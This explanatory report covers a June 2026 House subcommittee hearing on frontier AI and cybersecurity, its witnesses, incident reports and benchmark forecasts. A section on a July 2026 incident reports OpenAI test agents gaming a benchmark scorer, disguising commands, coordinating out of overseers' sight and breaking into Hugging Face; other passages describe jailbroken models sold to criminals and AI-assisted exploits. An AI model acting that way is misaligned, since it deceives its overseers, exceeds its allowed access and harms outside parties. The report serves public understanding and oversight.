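# The June 2026 House Hearing on Frontier AI and Cybersecurity

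## The hearing, its witnesses and the terms they used

On June 4, 2026, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a public hearing on how new artificial intelligence models are changing computer security. These models can search software for flaws that would let an intruder in, which makes them useful to both defenders and attackers. The hearing was titled "The AI Security Landscape", and its subtitle referred to the effect of frontier models, agentic AI and AI coding tools on cybersecurity and on the resilience of critical infrastructure (services such as power, water and hospitals).

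The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, part of the House Committee on Homeland Security, called the hearing. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chaired it. Delia Ramirez of Illinois was the ranking member, the panel's senior Democrat. The committee's official notice, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists four witnesses: Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

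Only two other members asked questions. Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked how rural hospitals and water districts could keep up with faster attacks, and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, pressed the witnesses on whether government vetting of new models should be compulsory. Ogles raised China several times. Ramirez asked mostly about surveillance and about who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

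Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, published a lightly edited transcript on the news site Tech Policy Press. It contains transcription errors, such as "open way" for "open-weight", so the written testimony is the better guide where the two overlap. The written testimony is also sometimes more careful. For example, Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, separates the attacks that Google has confirmed from those it only infers, which she did not do in her spoken opening statement.

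### Why the hearing came in June

The committee's interest in AI-assisted attacks had grown the previous autumn, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations worldwide. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, the hackers got Claude to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing for legitimate companies. On November 26, 2025, the chairmen asked three companies to send witnesses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

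That hearing, held jointly with the subcommittee on oversight on December 17, also covered quantum computing and cloud services. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), from the Republican majority, summarizes the main exchanges. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, called for companies and government to share intelligence about attacks as they happen. Royal Hansen of Google argued that defenders outnumber attackers but need the same automation. The other two witnesses were Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange and Michael Coates of Seven Hill Ventures.

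CyberScoop's *House panel poised to hold hearing centered on AI impact on cyber* described the June hearing as the subcommittee's second on the subject, which is right only if the count is limited to hearings on the newest models. Bennie Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, had already mentioned "multiple hearings" on AI and cybersecurity over several years in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2025).

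The large change between December and June was Claude Mythos Preview (hereafter Mythos), which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that Mythos is a general-purpose model. Finding software flaws is one of its many abilities. Anthropic held it back from general sale and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The aim was to let software makers search their own products for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

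The first 50 or so partners ran Mythos on their own code and shared methods with one another, while outside firms helped sort real findings from false ones. Many partners now also use the model to write fixes and check new software before release. On June 2, two days before the hearing, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare much better represented. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, though the announcement does not include a method for that figure. It also said a general release would need safeguards against misuse that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built.

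Ogles told the hearing that a model "judged too dangerous to release publicly" had gone to roughly fifty large companies. Anthropic had made that judgement itself, and the number was from April.

Committee members had also met privately with Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Anthropic staff demonstrated Mythos live at a closed briefing on May 13, after an earlier briefing with both companies. Neither Ogles nor Ramirez could attend on May 13, although Ramirez's staff were due to brief her afterwards. Ogles said at the time that he planned a hearing related to Mythos. The public hearing did discuss the model, but neither company had a witness there.

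President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the strongest models. Ogles said in his prepared remarks (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that the subcommittee would watch how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for cyber defence, carried out its part of the order. Joyce said that Google had only just received the order and was still working through the details.

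### The terms, with one example

Suppose a water utility's engineers log in from home to adjust the pumps, using a remote-access program from an outside software company. The program sets aside memory for a 64-character username but never checks the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an intruder who chooses the extra characters carefully can make the computer run commands.

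That mistake is a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software that lets someone break into, crash or take over a system. This kind is called a buffer overflow. In written testimony, Cable dated its discovery to 1972 and noted that even Mythos is finding such flaws. A flaw is a **zero-day** as long as the software company does not know about it or has not yet fixed it. An **exploit** is the code or method that makes use of the flaw, here a short script that sends the overlong username and opens the pump controls.

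The company's correction is a **patch**, which doesn't protect the utility until somebody installs it. In Guariglia's written testimony, the "patch gap" is the time between a fix becoming available and a given user installing it. A utility that updates its machines twice a year could have a gap of months. During that time the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the pumps are just as exposed, and attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw.

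The company could instead rewrite the program in a memory-safe programming language, which checks such lengths automatically. This would prevent every buffer overflow of this kind, including those nobody had found. Building software so that whole classes of vulnerability cannot arise is called **secure by design**. The intruder could still get into a memory-safe program by guessing a weak password.

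A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the witnesses' organisations define the term differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. In testimony for EFF, Guariglia uses the term only for the models that currently give the best answers to the hardest questions, and expects that a model at the frontier today will probably no longer be there within a couple of months. A model can therefore still meet the Forum's definition well after it stops meeting EFF's.

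A model on its own can read the source code of the remote-access program and report that the length check is missing. An **agent** is a model connected to software that also lets it take actions. An agent could start a copy of the program, send it longer and longer usernames, read the crash report and try again. The **harness** is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and this working loop. Guariglia's testimony compares the model to a brain in a jar and the agentic system to a lab assistant who carries out the brain's commands.

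The harness matters to the policy argument because it can make up for a weaker model. Joyce testified that attackers had already found vulnerabilities by pairing less sophisticated models with a purpose-built harness. Keeping Mythos away from attackers does not stop them from using those models.

An **open-weight model** is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Mythos is closed, so Anthropic can decide which water utility or software company may use it and can withdraw access later. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release, and users can remove the model's safeguards. A programme like Glasswing therefore depends on the model being closed, and the head start it gives lasts only until a comparable model is freely available. Anthropic expected many other companies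 to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### The witnesses, their interests and their main claims

**Sandra Joyce** is vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, the group that tracks hackers working for governments and for profit. She joined Google when it bought the security company Mandiant. Google develops frontier models and sells security services. In her testimony, she proposes a four-step cycle of preparing, scanning, repairing and monitoring, with Google's own CodeMender agent making the repairs.

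Joyce's main claim was that attackers already use AI to work faster and at larger scale, and that criminals had used it to develop a zero-day exploit. She expected attackers to have the initiative for a time, while defenders are still hardening existing software. Her evidence was incident reports from Google's investigators. Unlike laboratory tests, these describe real attacks, but Google holds the underlying records and outsiders see only what it publishes. Joyce acknowledged that the criminal exploit was the only confirmed case of an AI-built zero-day, and she presented governments' use of such exploits as an inference.

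**Chris Meserole** is executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies set up in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their fees fund it and their representatives make up its board. The Forum says it does not lobby, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate particular policies. He came close to doing so when he asked for clearer antitrust guidance so that his members could discuss how to counter adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another company's outputs at large scale and against that company's terms of service. His members have a commercial reason to want distillation of this kind stopped, whatever its effect on security.

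He claimed that the new models' cyber abilities follow a trend visible for nearly two years and should have surprised nobody. He relied on test scores, a forecast from early 2025 and earlier published cases of AI systems finding flaws. Anyone can check most of this evidence. He added that adversarial distillation makes the danger worse because it passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. For this he relied largely on reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all members of the Forum.

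**Jack Cable** co-founded Corridor and was its chief executive at the time of the hearing. Corridor sells software that steers AI coding tools away from insecure code and reviews what they write. In March, Corridor (2026) announced that it had raised $25 million at a valuation of $200 million. On October 28, *Corridor is Joining Cognition* (Cable and Ramaswami, 2026) announced that the company was joining Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin. Cable had asked Congress to enable AI coding across the federal government and its contractors, with mandatory security guardrails. Such a law would create customers for Corridor, and now for Cognition too. But his case for prevention predates Corridor, since he had helped build the Secure by Design initiative at CISA.

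Cable mainly argued that AI now finds flaws faster than people fix them, while coding agents add new ones because they write so much code. He said the answer is to prevent whole classes of vulnerability instead of patching them one at a time. His three kinds of evidence differed considerably in strength: counts published by Anthropic and the makers of affected software, an academic test of AI-written code, and figures from Corridor's own customers, which he gave without the underlying data.

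**Matthew Guariglia** is a senior policy analyst at EFF, which campaigns and litigates for privacy and free expression online. EFF reports more than 30,000 dues-paying members and says that companies provide less than five percent of its funding. It sells nothing in this market, but his testimony included several of its long-standing positions, including support for limits on warrantless surveillance and on government purchases of personal data.

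He argued that government agencies should disclose the flaws they find and help fix them, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw kept secret. He also argued that AI makes mass surveillance so cheap that Congress must limit what agencies collect. His evidence was historical and legal, and included cases in which hostile governments and criminals got hold of flaws that the National Security Agency had kept for its own use. These cases show that the harm can happen, but not how often it does.

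Google's fees help fund the Forum, so two of the four witnesses had a link to Google. No witness ran a water system, a hospital or a local government's computers, and none represented CISA.

### What a hearing can do

The witnesses testified under oath. A witness who knowingly lies risks prosecution, but the oath does not make it a crime to be mistaken or too optimistic. The members were not under oath. One of them, Magaziner, said that large financial institutions, which he did not name, had privately told him about thousands of flaws they had found with Mythos.

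Members had five minutes each per round, too little to work through a benchmark or an incident report. They can follow up in writing, and Ogles kept the record open for ten days. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025), the printed record of the December hearing, has an appendix of such follow-up questions, from Representative James Walkinshaw to each of the four witnesses. House witnesses also file a disclosure form. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) posted Logan Graham's, which covers government agreements and foreign payments. A reader would not learn from such a form that a witness's company sells the remedy he recommends.

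A hearing does not make law or settle questions of fact or liability. Ramirez asked Guariglia who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous AI system defending a city's water supply wrongly shut down a healthy system. He said he did not know. She then asked what recourse a community with little money would have, and he was not sure of that either.

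## Incident reports: how attackers have used AI

Joyce took almost all her evidence that AI had made attacks larger, faster and more sophisticated from the May 11 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report that her own group, Google Threat Intelligence Group, updates every few months. The report is based on break-ins the group had handled, activity involving Google's Gemini models and the group's own research.

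### The zero-day that criminals developed with AI

In the most important case, several prominent criminal hackers were planning together to attack many targets at once. Google found a script among their exploits that targeted a popular open-source tool administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The script bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code from a phone) after the password. An intruder still needed a valid username and password. Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

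Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. It based this on the script, which had a textbook layout, detailed help menus, long explanatory comments like those in tutorials, and a severity score for the flaw that Google believed a model had made up. Google did not believe the model was Gemini and did not say which model it was.

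These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since the script would contain the same comments if a criminal had found the flaw by hand and then asked a chatbot for the code. The type of flaw somewhat supports Google's case. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login code, trusting something that the code should have checked. Standard scanners look for crashes and mishandled input, and this mistake caused neither. A language model can work out what a login check is for and notice an exception that defeats it, so AI could plausibly have found the flaw, but a patient human reader could have found it too.

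Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and a patch followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). SiliconANGLE also reported that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit's use. Joyce testified that Google and the maker had dealt with the flaw "before mass exploitation could occur". In May her group had written only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The May wording fits the evidence better, because the campaign might have failed even if Google had not intervened.

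### State hackers, and an attack on AI software

In Joyce's next case, a group that Google suspects of links to China used AI agents to target a Japanese technology company and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and used it to choose its next scanning tool. Other agents searched for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google thought this kind of set-up could search many targets with very little human oversight. Google did not report that the agents got into either organisation.

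APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judged that the group could hardly have managed the resulting collection of exploits without AI. Since the vulnerabilities were publicly known rather than zero-days, the collection would mostly threaten organisations that had been slow to install patches.

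AI was the target in Joyce's fourth case. In late March, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, publicly known as TeamPCP, claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. One was LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to AI models from different developers. The group planted code that stole passwords and access keys from systems where other people built software with these projects. It made money from the stolen keys by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. In a supply-chain compromise like this one, the attacker reaches many victims through a component they all trust. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on numerous break-ins that followed.

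Google's account does not mention UNC6780 using AI. The case is good evidence that companies take on new risks when they adopt AI software, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has made attackers more capable.

Ogles went further than Joyce on China. In his opening statement, according to Hendrix's transcript, he asked the audience to imagine Chinese state hackers who were already inside American power and water systems having a model that finds unknown flaws. The description fits Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that US agencies said in February 2024 had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. Those break-ins were real, but Ogles's example added a hypothetical use of AI. Joyce's written testimony does not mention Volt Typhoon.

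### Malware that calls a model, and ransomware for beginners

One of the two cases Meserole added was malware (malicious software) that calls on a general-purpose model while it is running. Security software can be trained to recognise the instructions that ordinary malware carries, but this kind is harder to recognise because it gets new code from the model each time.

His source was the November 2025 edition of the tracker, in which Google Threat Intelligence Group named two families of such malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Google described the technique as "still nascent", which Meserole left out. By May 2026 Google had a more developed example, an Android program called PROMPTSPY that the security company ESET had first identified. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns. Google disabled the accounts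 and other assets behind it, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store. Such malware depends on someone else's model, which gives the model's owner a chance to cut it off, so PROMPTSPY's makers built in a way to replace its access keys.

The other case was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Meserole testified that relatively unsophisticated criminals were now making and selling AI-generated ransomware at a profit. He cited a threat report that Anthropic published in August 2025, but gave no figures for sales or victims. If people who could not write ransomware themselves can now sell it, AI has increased the number of capable criminals as well as helping the existing ones. But in a footnote, Meserole called it an open question which groups of attackers would benefit most.

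Criminals like these rarely need their own model. Sellers in a small underground market offer chatbots that will supposedly help with anything. Some are jailbroken commercial models, meaning that the seller has found a way around the developer's safeguards. In the tracker's February 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the sellers of one such product, Xanthorox, advertised it as an independent model when it ran on jailbroken commercial ones. The May edition described a related trade in access, in which hackers pool accounts from several AI companies, register new ones automatically and exploit free trials. This keeps their costs down and makes them harder to ban.

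This dependence helps defenders. As long as criminals rent the large companies' models, those companies can see some of the misuse and close accounts. They would no longer see it if the criminals switched to running open-weight models on their own computers.

### What Joyce saw and what she inferred

Joyce inferred that states were doing significant research of their own, and she expected that AI-developed zero-days beyond the one confirmed case were already in use. John Hultquist, her group's chief analyst, had made a stronger claim in May, saying in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that there were "probably many more" for each zero-day that Google could trace to AI.

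The inference is reasonable. Google recognised that AI was used in the one case it confirmed because the criminals had left the model's comments in the script. A more careful group would have deleted them, and state hackers are usually more careful than criminals. But the same reasoning would hold however many hidden cases there were, so Congress can't use it to judge how large the problem is.

Most of the evidence in these reports shows that something can happen, but not how often. Google sees attacks on its own products and on the organisations that call in its investigators, and it chooses which ones to publish. An increase in published cases might mean more attacks, better detection or more interest in the subject. Estimating a rate would require checking a representative sample of break-ins for AI use, and nobody at the hearing offered such a sample.

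It is also hard to tell how much AI added. APT45 was hacking before it had language models, so measuring their effect would require knowing what the group would have managed without them. Google's view that the work would have been impractical without AI is an expert judgement rather than a comparison. In its May report, Google also wrote that attackers most commonly use language models for research and troubleshooting, much as everyone else does, and it found that AI had not produced any breakthrough in propaganda campaigns.

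Joyce's cases matter, because one working zero-day in criminal hands is enough to justify preparing for more. But they cannot support her broader statement about the scale, speed and sophistication of attacks, because the testimony gives examples but no measurements.

### Threat reports since the hearing

Google has published two more editions since June. The September 8 edition described attackers who used AI agents to take over a cloud computing resource and then plan, build and run a campaign that stole login details on a large scale. The operation took less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that the agent scanned for vulnerabilities, fixed problems as they came up and changed the internet addresses it was using, all without constant human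 direction. It also describes a separate system Google found, partly run by agents, that was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets.

The National CIO Review also reported that Google had not yet seen an AI system exploit zero-days against live targets entirely on its own. In the criminals' campaign, people did the planning and AI only helped to prepare the exploit.

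By the November 16 edition, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) had reported that Google found an AI system that wrote and launched exploits with no human involved. The flaws it exploited already had patches, so the case strongly supports Joyce's warning that agents would take advantage of slow patching, but it doesn't bear on her expectation about hidden zero-days. The difference between patched flaws and zero-days may not matter much to a water utility that patches twice a year.

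Hultquist said in September that it was safe to assume all attackers now used AI "in some capacity". That is probably right, but it covers everything from the November system to a criminal using a chatbot to correct the spelling in a scam email. In *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Townsend (2026) took a more specific message from the September edition, one that bears on the question Meserole had left open. If the headline is right, weaker groups are gaining a great deal.

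Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, also came out in September 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russia-linked group used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to systems under their own control.

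Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic must have some idea of this number, and publishing it would do more to establish how common misuse is than another set of case studies. Martin credited the report for including technical indicators that security teams can look for in their own networks. Outsiders can use these to check at least part of what Anthropic found.

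### Joyce's argument about harnesses

Joyce argued that attackers with a purpose-built harness can automate their research without a breakthrough model. This casts some doubt on whether attackers without Mythos are at a real disadvantage, as the policy of giving it only to selected organisations assumes.

Much of the work of finding a vulnerability consists of repeatedly trying an input, looking at the result and adjusting. A weak model that is right one time in fifty is of little use to someone typing questions by hand, but it may be good enough in a harness that runs it thousands of times, records what failed and tests each answer automatically. The harness can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Google saw hackers experimenting with an add-on that gives a model access to more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which a Chinese bug-reporting platform had collected between 2010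 and 2016. Google thinks such examples help a model spot logic errors it might otherwise miss.

The evidence that this works for attackers is incomplete, because Joyce gave no case where both the model and the result are known. The suspected Chinese group built its system from open-source parts, but Google didn't report what it achieved. Google identified neither the model used for the confirmed zero-day nor any harness around that model.

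Anthropic's September report is more helpful. The misuse it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none involved Mythos-class models or Claude Fable. The Russia-linked hackers therefore found less powerful models worth using against well-defended targets, as would be expected if Joyce's argument is right. But the report would look the same if restricting Mythos had worked exactly as intended, because attackers could not have misused a model they couldn't reach.

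These two readings are compatible. Restricting the strongest model can deny attackers the flaws that only it can find, and a better model in the same harness will presumably find more of them. The restriction does nothing about flaws that models already on sale can find. Joyce's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat restricted access as general protection for defenders, but it does not show that the restriction is useless. Her argument also has an encouraging implication that she did not mention, which is that a hospital or software company outside Project Glasswing could put an ordinary model in a good harness and search its own systems for flaws, if it has someone to fix them.

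Restricted access has another gap. The developer itself still runs the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about a month after the hearing, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without a human attacker directing them. The witnesses and members had discussed foreign governments, criminals and companies that copy models, but not this kind of attacker.

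METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal store of software packages, where they noticed traces of one another's activity and started to leave messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

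Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right proof for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they expected the scoring system to check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check. Hundreds of agents then joined collective projects to deceive the scorer. One grew into the attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 700 agents. METR concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

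The evidence here is much richer than in Google's or Anthropic's cases. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, so they did not have to guess at AI's role from the style of a script. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

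The investigation covered little more than the week of July 7 to 13. Redwood Research pointed to a presentation at the Black Hat security conference in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, before the House hearing. OpenAI also said that the agents' compromise of its systems had continued after July 13. Both were outside the scope that OpenAI had agreed with the investigators, so the public has only the company's account of them.

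Threat reports like Joyce's start with a malicious person or group, whose accounts a company can close, but in the July incident the user was OpenAI itself. Redwood Research estimated that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, and most of the rest appears to have come from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Rules about which customers may use a model would not have prevented this attack, but it might have been prevented by isolating the test systems better or by having someone watch the message board while the agents were still planning.

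## Benchmarks and forecasts: could the new models have been foreseen?

About a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Meserole told the subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that the hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump. His point was that policymakers had missed a change they could have followed in public, not that these abilities were harmless.

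Whether he is right affects what Congress should do next. If published trends were enough to predict Mythos, lawmakers can prepare for later models by watching those trends. Otherwise, the government has a stronger reason to want to see new models before release.

### How the 2025 forecast worked

Meserole's main evidence was a forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). His footnote dates the paper to March 2026, but it first appeared in February 2025, so it was a real prediction. The paper forecast performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring) in which an agent gets a real bug report and has to fix the code.

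The method had two steps. The researchers took the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and drew a straight line through those ratings against release dates. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The constants a and b come from models that already have both a rating and a score. The curve flattens near the top because no score can exceed 100%. To forecast a future score, the researchers extended the line to a later date and put the resulting rating into the formula.

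They chose this method after testing six methods on 38 older models. In each test, they fitted the method to earlier models and used it to predict later ones. The chosen method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Another method did slightly better, at 8.2, but it needed benchmark results that were not available for every new model.

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple harnesses and 87% for the best available, because the harness changes the score so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the tasks in their own simple harness and 62% in the best public one. Meserole cited only the 87% forecast, which is the fairer comparison for scores that companies publish about their own models.

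The researchers acknowledged that their forecast was uncertain, because there were few frontier models to fit a line to and some of their tests looked only two months ahead. They also warned that models trained to reason at length might improve faster than forecast. Their best guess for a score of 90% was March 2026, but the 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, which is wide enough to make the forecast hard to prove wrong.

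### Points, failures and odds

According to Meserole, the leading models at the start of 2026 (Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) all scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. He called the forecast "largely on point" and Mythos only "slightly above" it. That is a fair description in percentage points, but they make differences near the top of a scale look small. Even a perfect model would have beaten the forecast by only 13 points.

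| | Score | Failure rate | Odds of success | When the forecast line reaches this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, early 2026 | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | about September 2025 |
| Forecast for January 2026 | 87% | 13% | 6.7 to 1 | January 2026 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | 93% | 7% | 13.3 to 1 | about June 2026 |

Mythos failed about half as many tasks as the forecast implied, and about a third as many as the leading models from the start of the year. Its odds of success were twice the forecast odds and more than three times those of the earlier models.

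Odds suit this forecast better than percentage points because, on its S-shaped curve, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line over time. The last column of the table uses that line, drawn from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to 87% a year later. The line reaches 90% in March 2026, which matches the paper's own date. By this rough calculation, the leading models were about four months behind the forecast and Mythos was about two months ahead of it.

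Meserole's "slightly above" is therefore accurate relative to the 2025 forecast. But Mythos improved on the models just before it by nine or ten months of forecast progress in only a few months, so someone who had watched the scores and ignored the forecast would have had good reason to be surprised. When scores are close to 100%, however, the odds depend heavily on a few tasks, some of which may be faulty.

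### From coding to hacking

A forecast about coding can't settle a claim about hacking. SWE-bench gives the agent a description of the bug, whereas a hacker often has to find an unreported flaw and then build an exploit for it. The skills overlap, since both involve reading unfamiliar code and finding out why it misbehaves. Models that get better at coding are therefore likely to get better at hacking, but a coding forecast doesn't show how fast.

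The paper also contained a forecast about hacking, which Meserole did not mention. It predicted the best score on Cybench, a benchmark that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. In these "capture-the-flag" tasks, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to be 66% in January 2026 and to reach 90% around December 2026. Their 95% interval for the date of reaching 90% began in April 2026.

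Mythos completed every Cybench task that April, as Meserole testified. On the only hacking benchmark in the paper, AI was therefore at least eight months ahead of the researchers' best guess and at the edge of their interval. This may be partly because few people had tried to build good harnesses for Cybench when the researchers made the forecast, which would have kept early scores low. The result also does not prove that Mythos broke the trend, because an earlier model could already have passed 90%. Still, the paper underestimated progress in hacking, which is awkward for Meserole because he used it to show that progress was on trend.

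### Meserole's cases of AI finding flaws

As more direct evidence, he cited cases in which AI systems found vulnerabilities in real software. In the summer of 2024, a team in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used an agent to find and patch a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. In late spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found 15 zero-days in open-source software using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. That August, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that its Big Sleep agent had discovered.

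The Berkeley team reported its zero-days along with CyberGym, a benchmark that tests something easier than finding unknown flaws. According to Epoch AI, CyberGym gives the model descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and for each one the model has to write code that crashes the program. A crash counts only if the same code doesn't crash the patched version, which is meant to ensure that the model has hit the right flaw. The 15 zero-days are better evidence for Meserole's argument than any CyberGym score, because nobody had described those flaws to the model.

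These cases show that AI could find unknown flaws well before Mythos, but they don't show a rate of improvement, because different teams searched different software with different budgets. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same measurement over time, so nobody could have used the counts of one, 15 and 20 to forecast what to expect in April 2026.

Meserole also pointed to a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network. He did not give the success rate, which was 3 out of 10 attempts according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Taking over the network, called "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

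Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack involving industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Steady progress can look like a jump on a test like this. Suppose that each of the 32 steps succeeds independently and that one failure ends the attack. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable would complete it about 52% of the time. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the actual figures will differ, but the effect is the same. Going from 16 steps to 22 is a large improvement, but it is less dramatic than going from no complete attacks to three. This helps Meserole's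 case, although complete attacks matter most to the network's owner.

### Analyses that found a break

A week after the hearing, the research organisation Epoch AI published the most thorough public attempt to check whether Mythos was a jump in hacking ability. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

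This is better evidence than the coding forecast because it measures hacking and uses many tests. It still has weak points, since Epoch AI read some of the scores off published charts and had to estimate the highest possible score on benchmarks with faulty or impossible tasks. But even the low end of its interval puts Mythos three months early.

The index mostly measures how well models build exploits. Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still distinguish between the best models. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that more flaws may have been reported after Mythos partly because spending on the search surged. Meserole's cases are all about finding flaws, so Epoch AI's analysis largely agrees with him there. It disagrees with him about exploits, for which he offered no comparable record. His general claim that the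 models' "advanced cyber capabilities" were on trend covered both.

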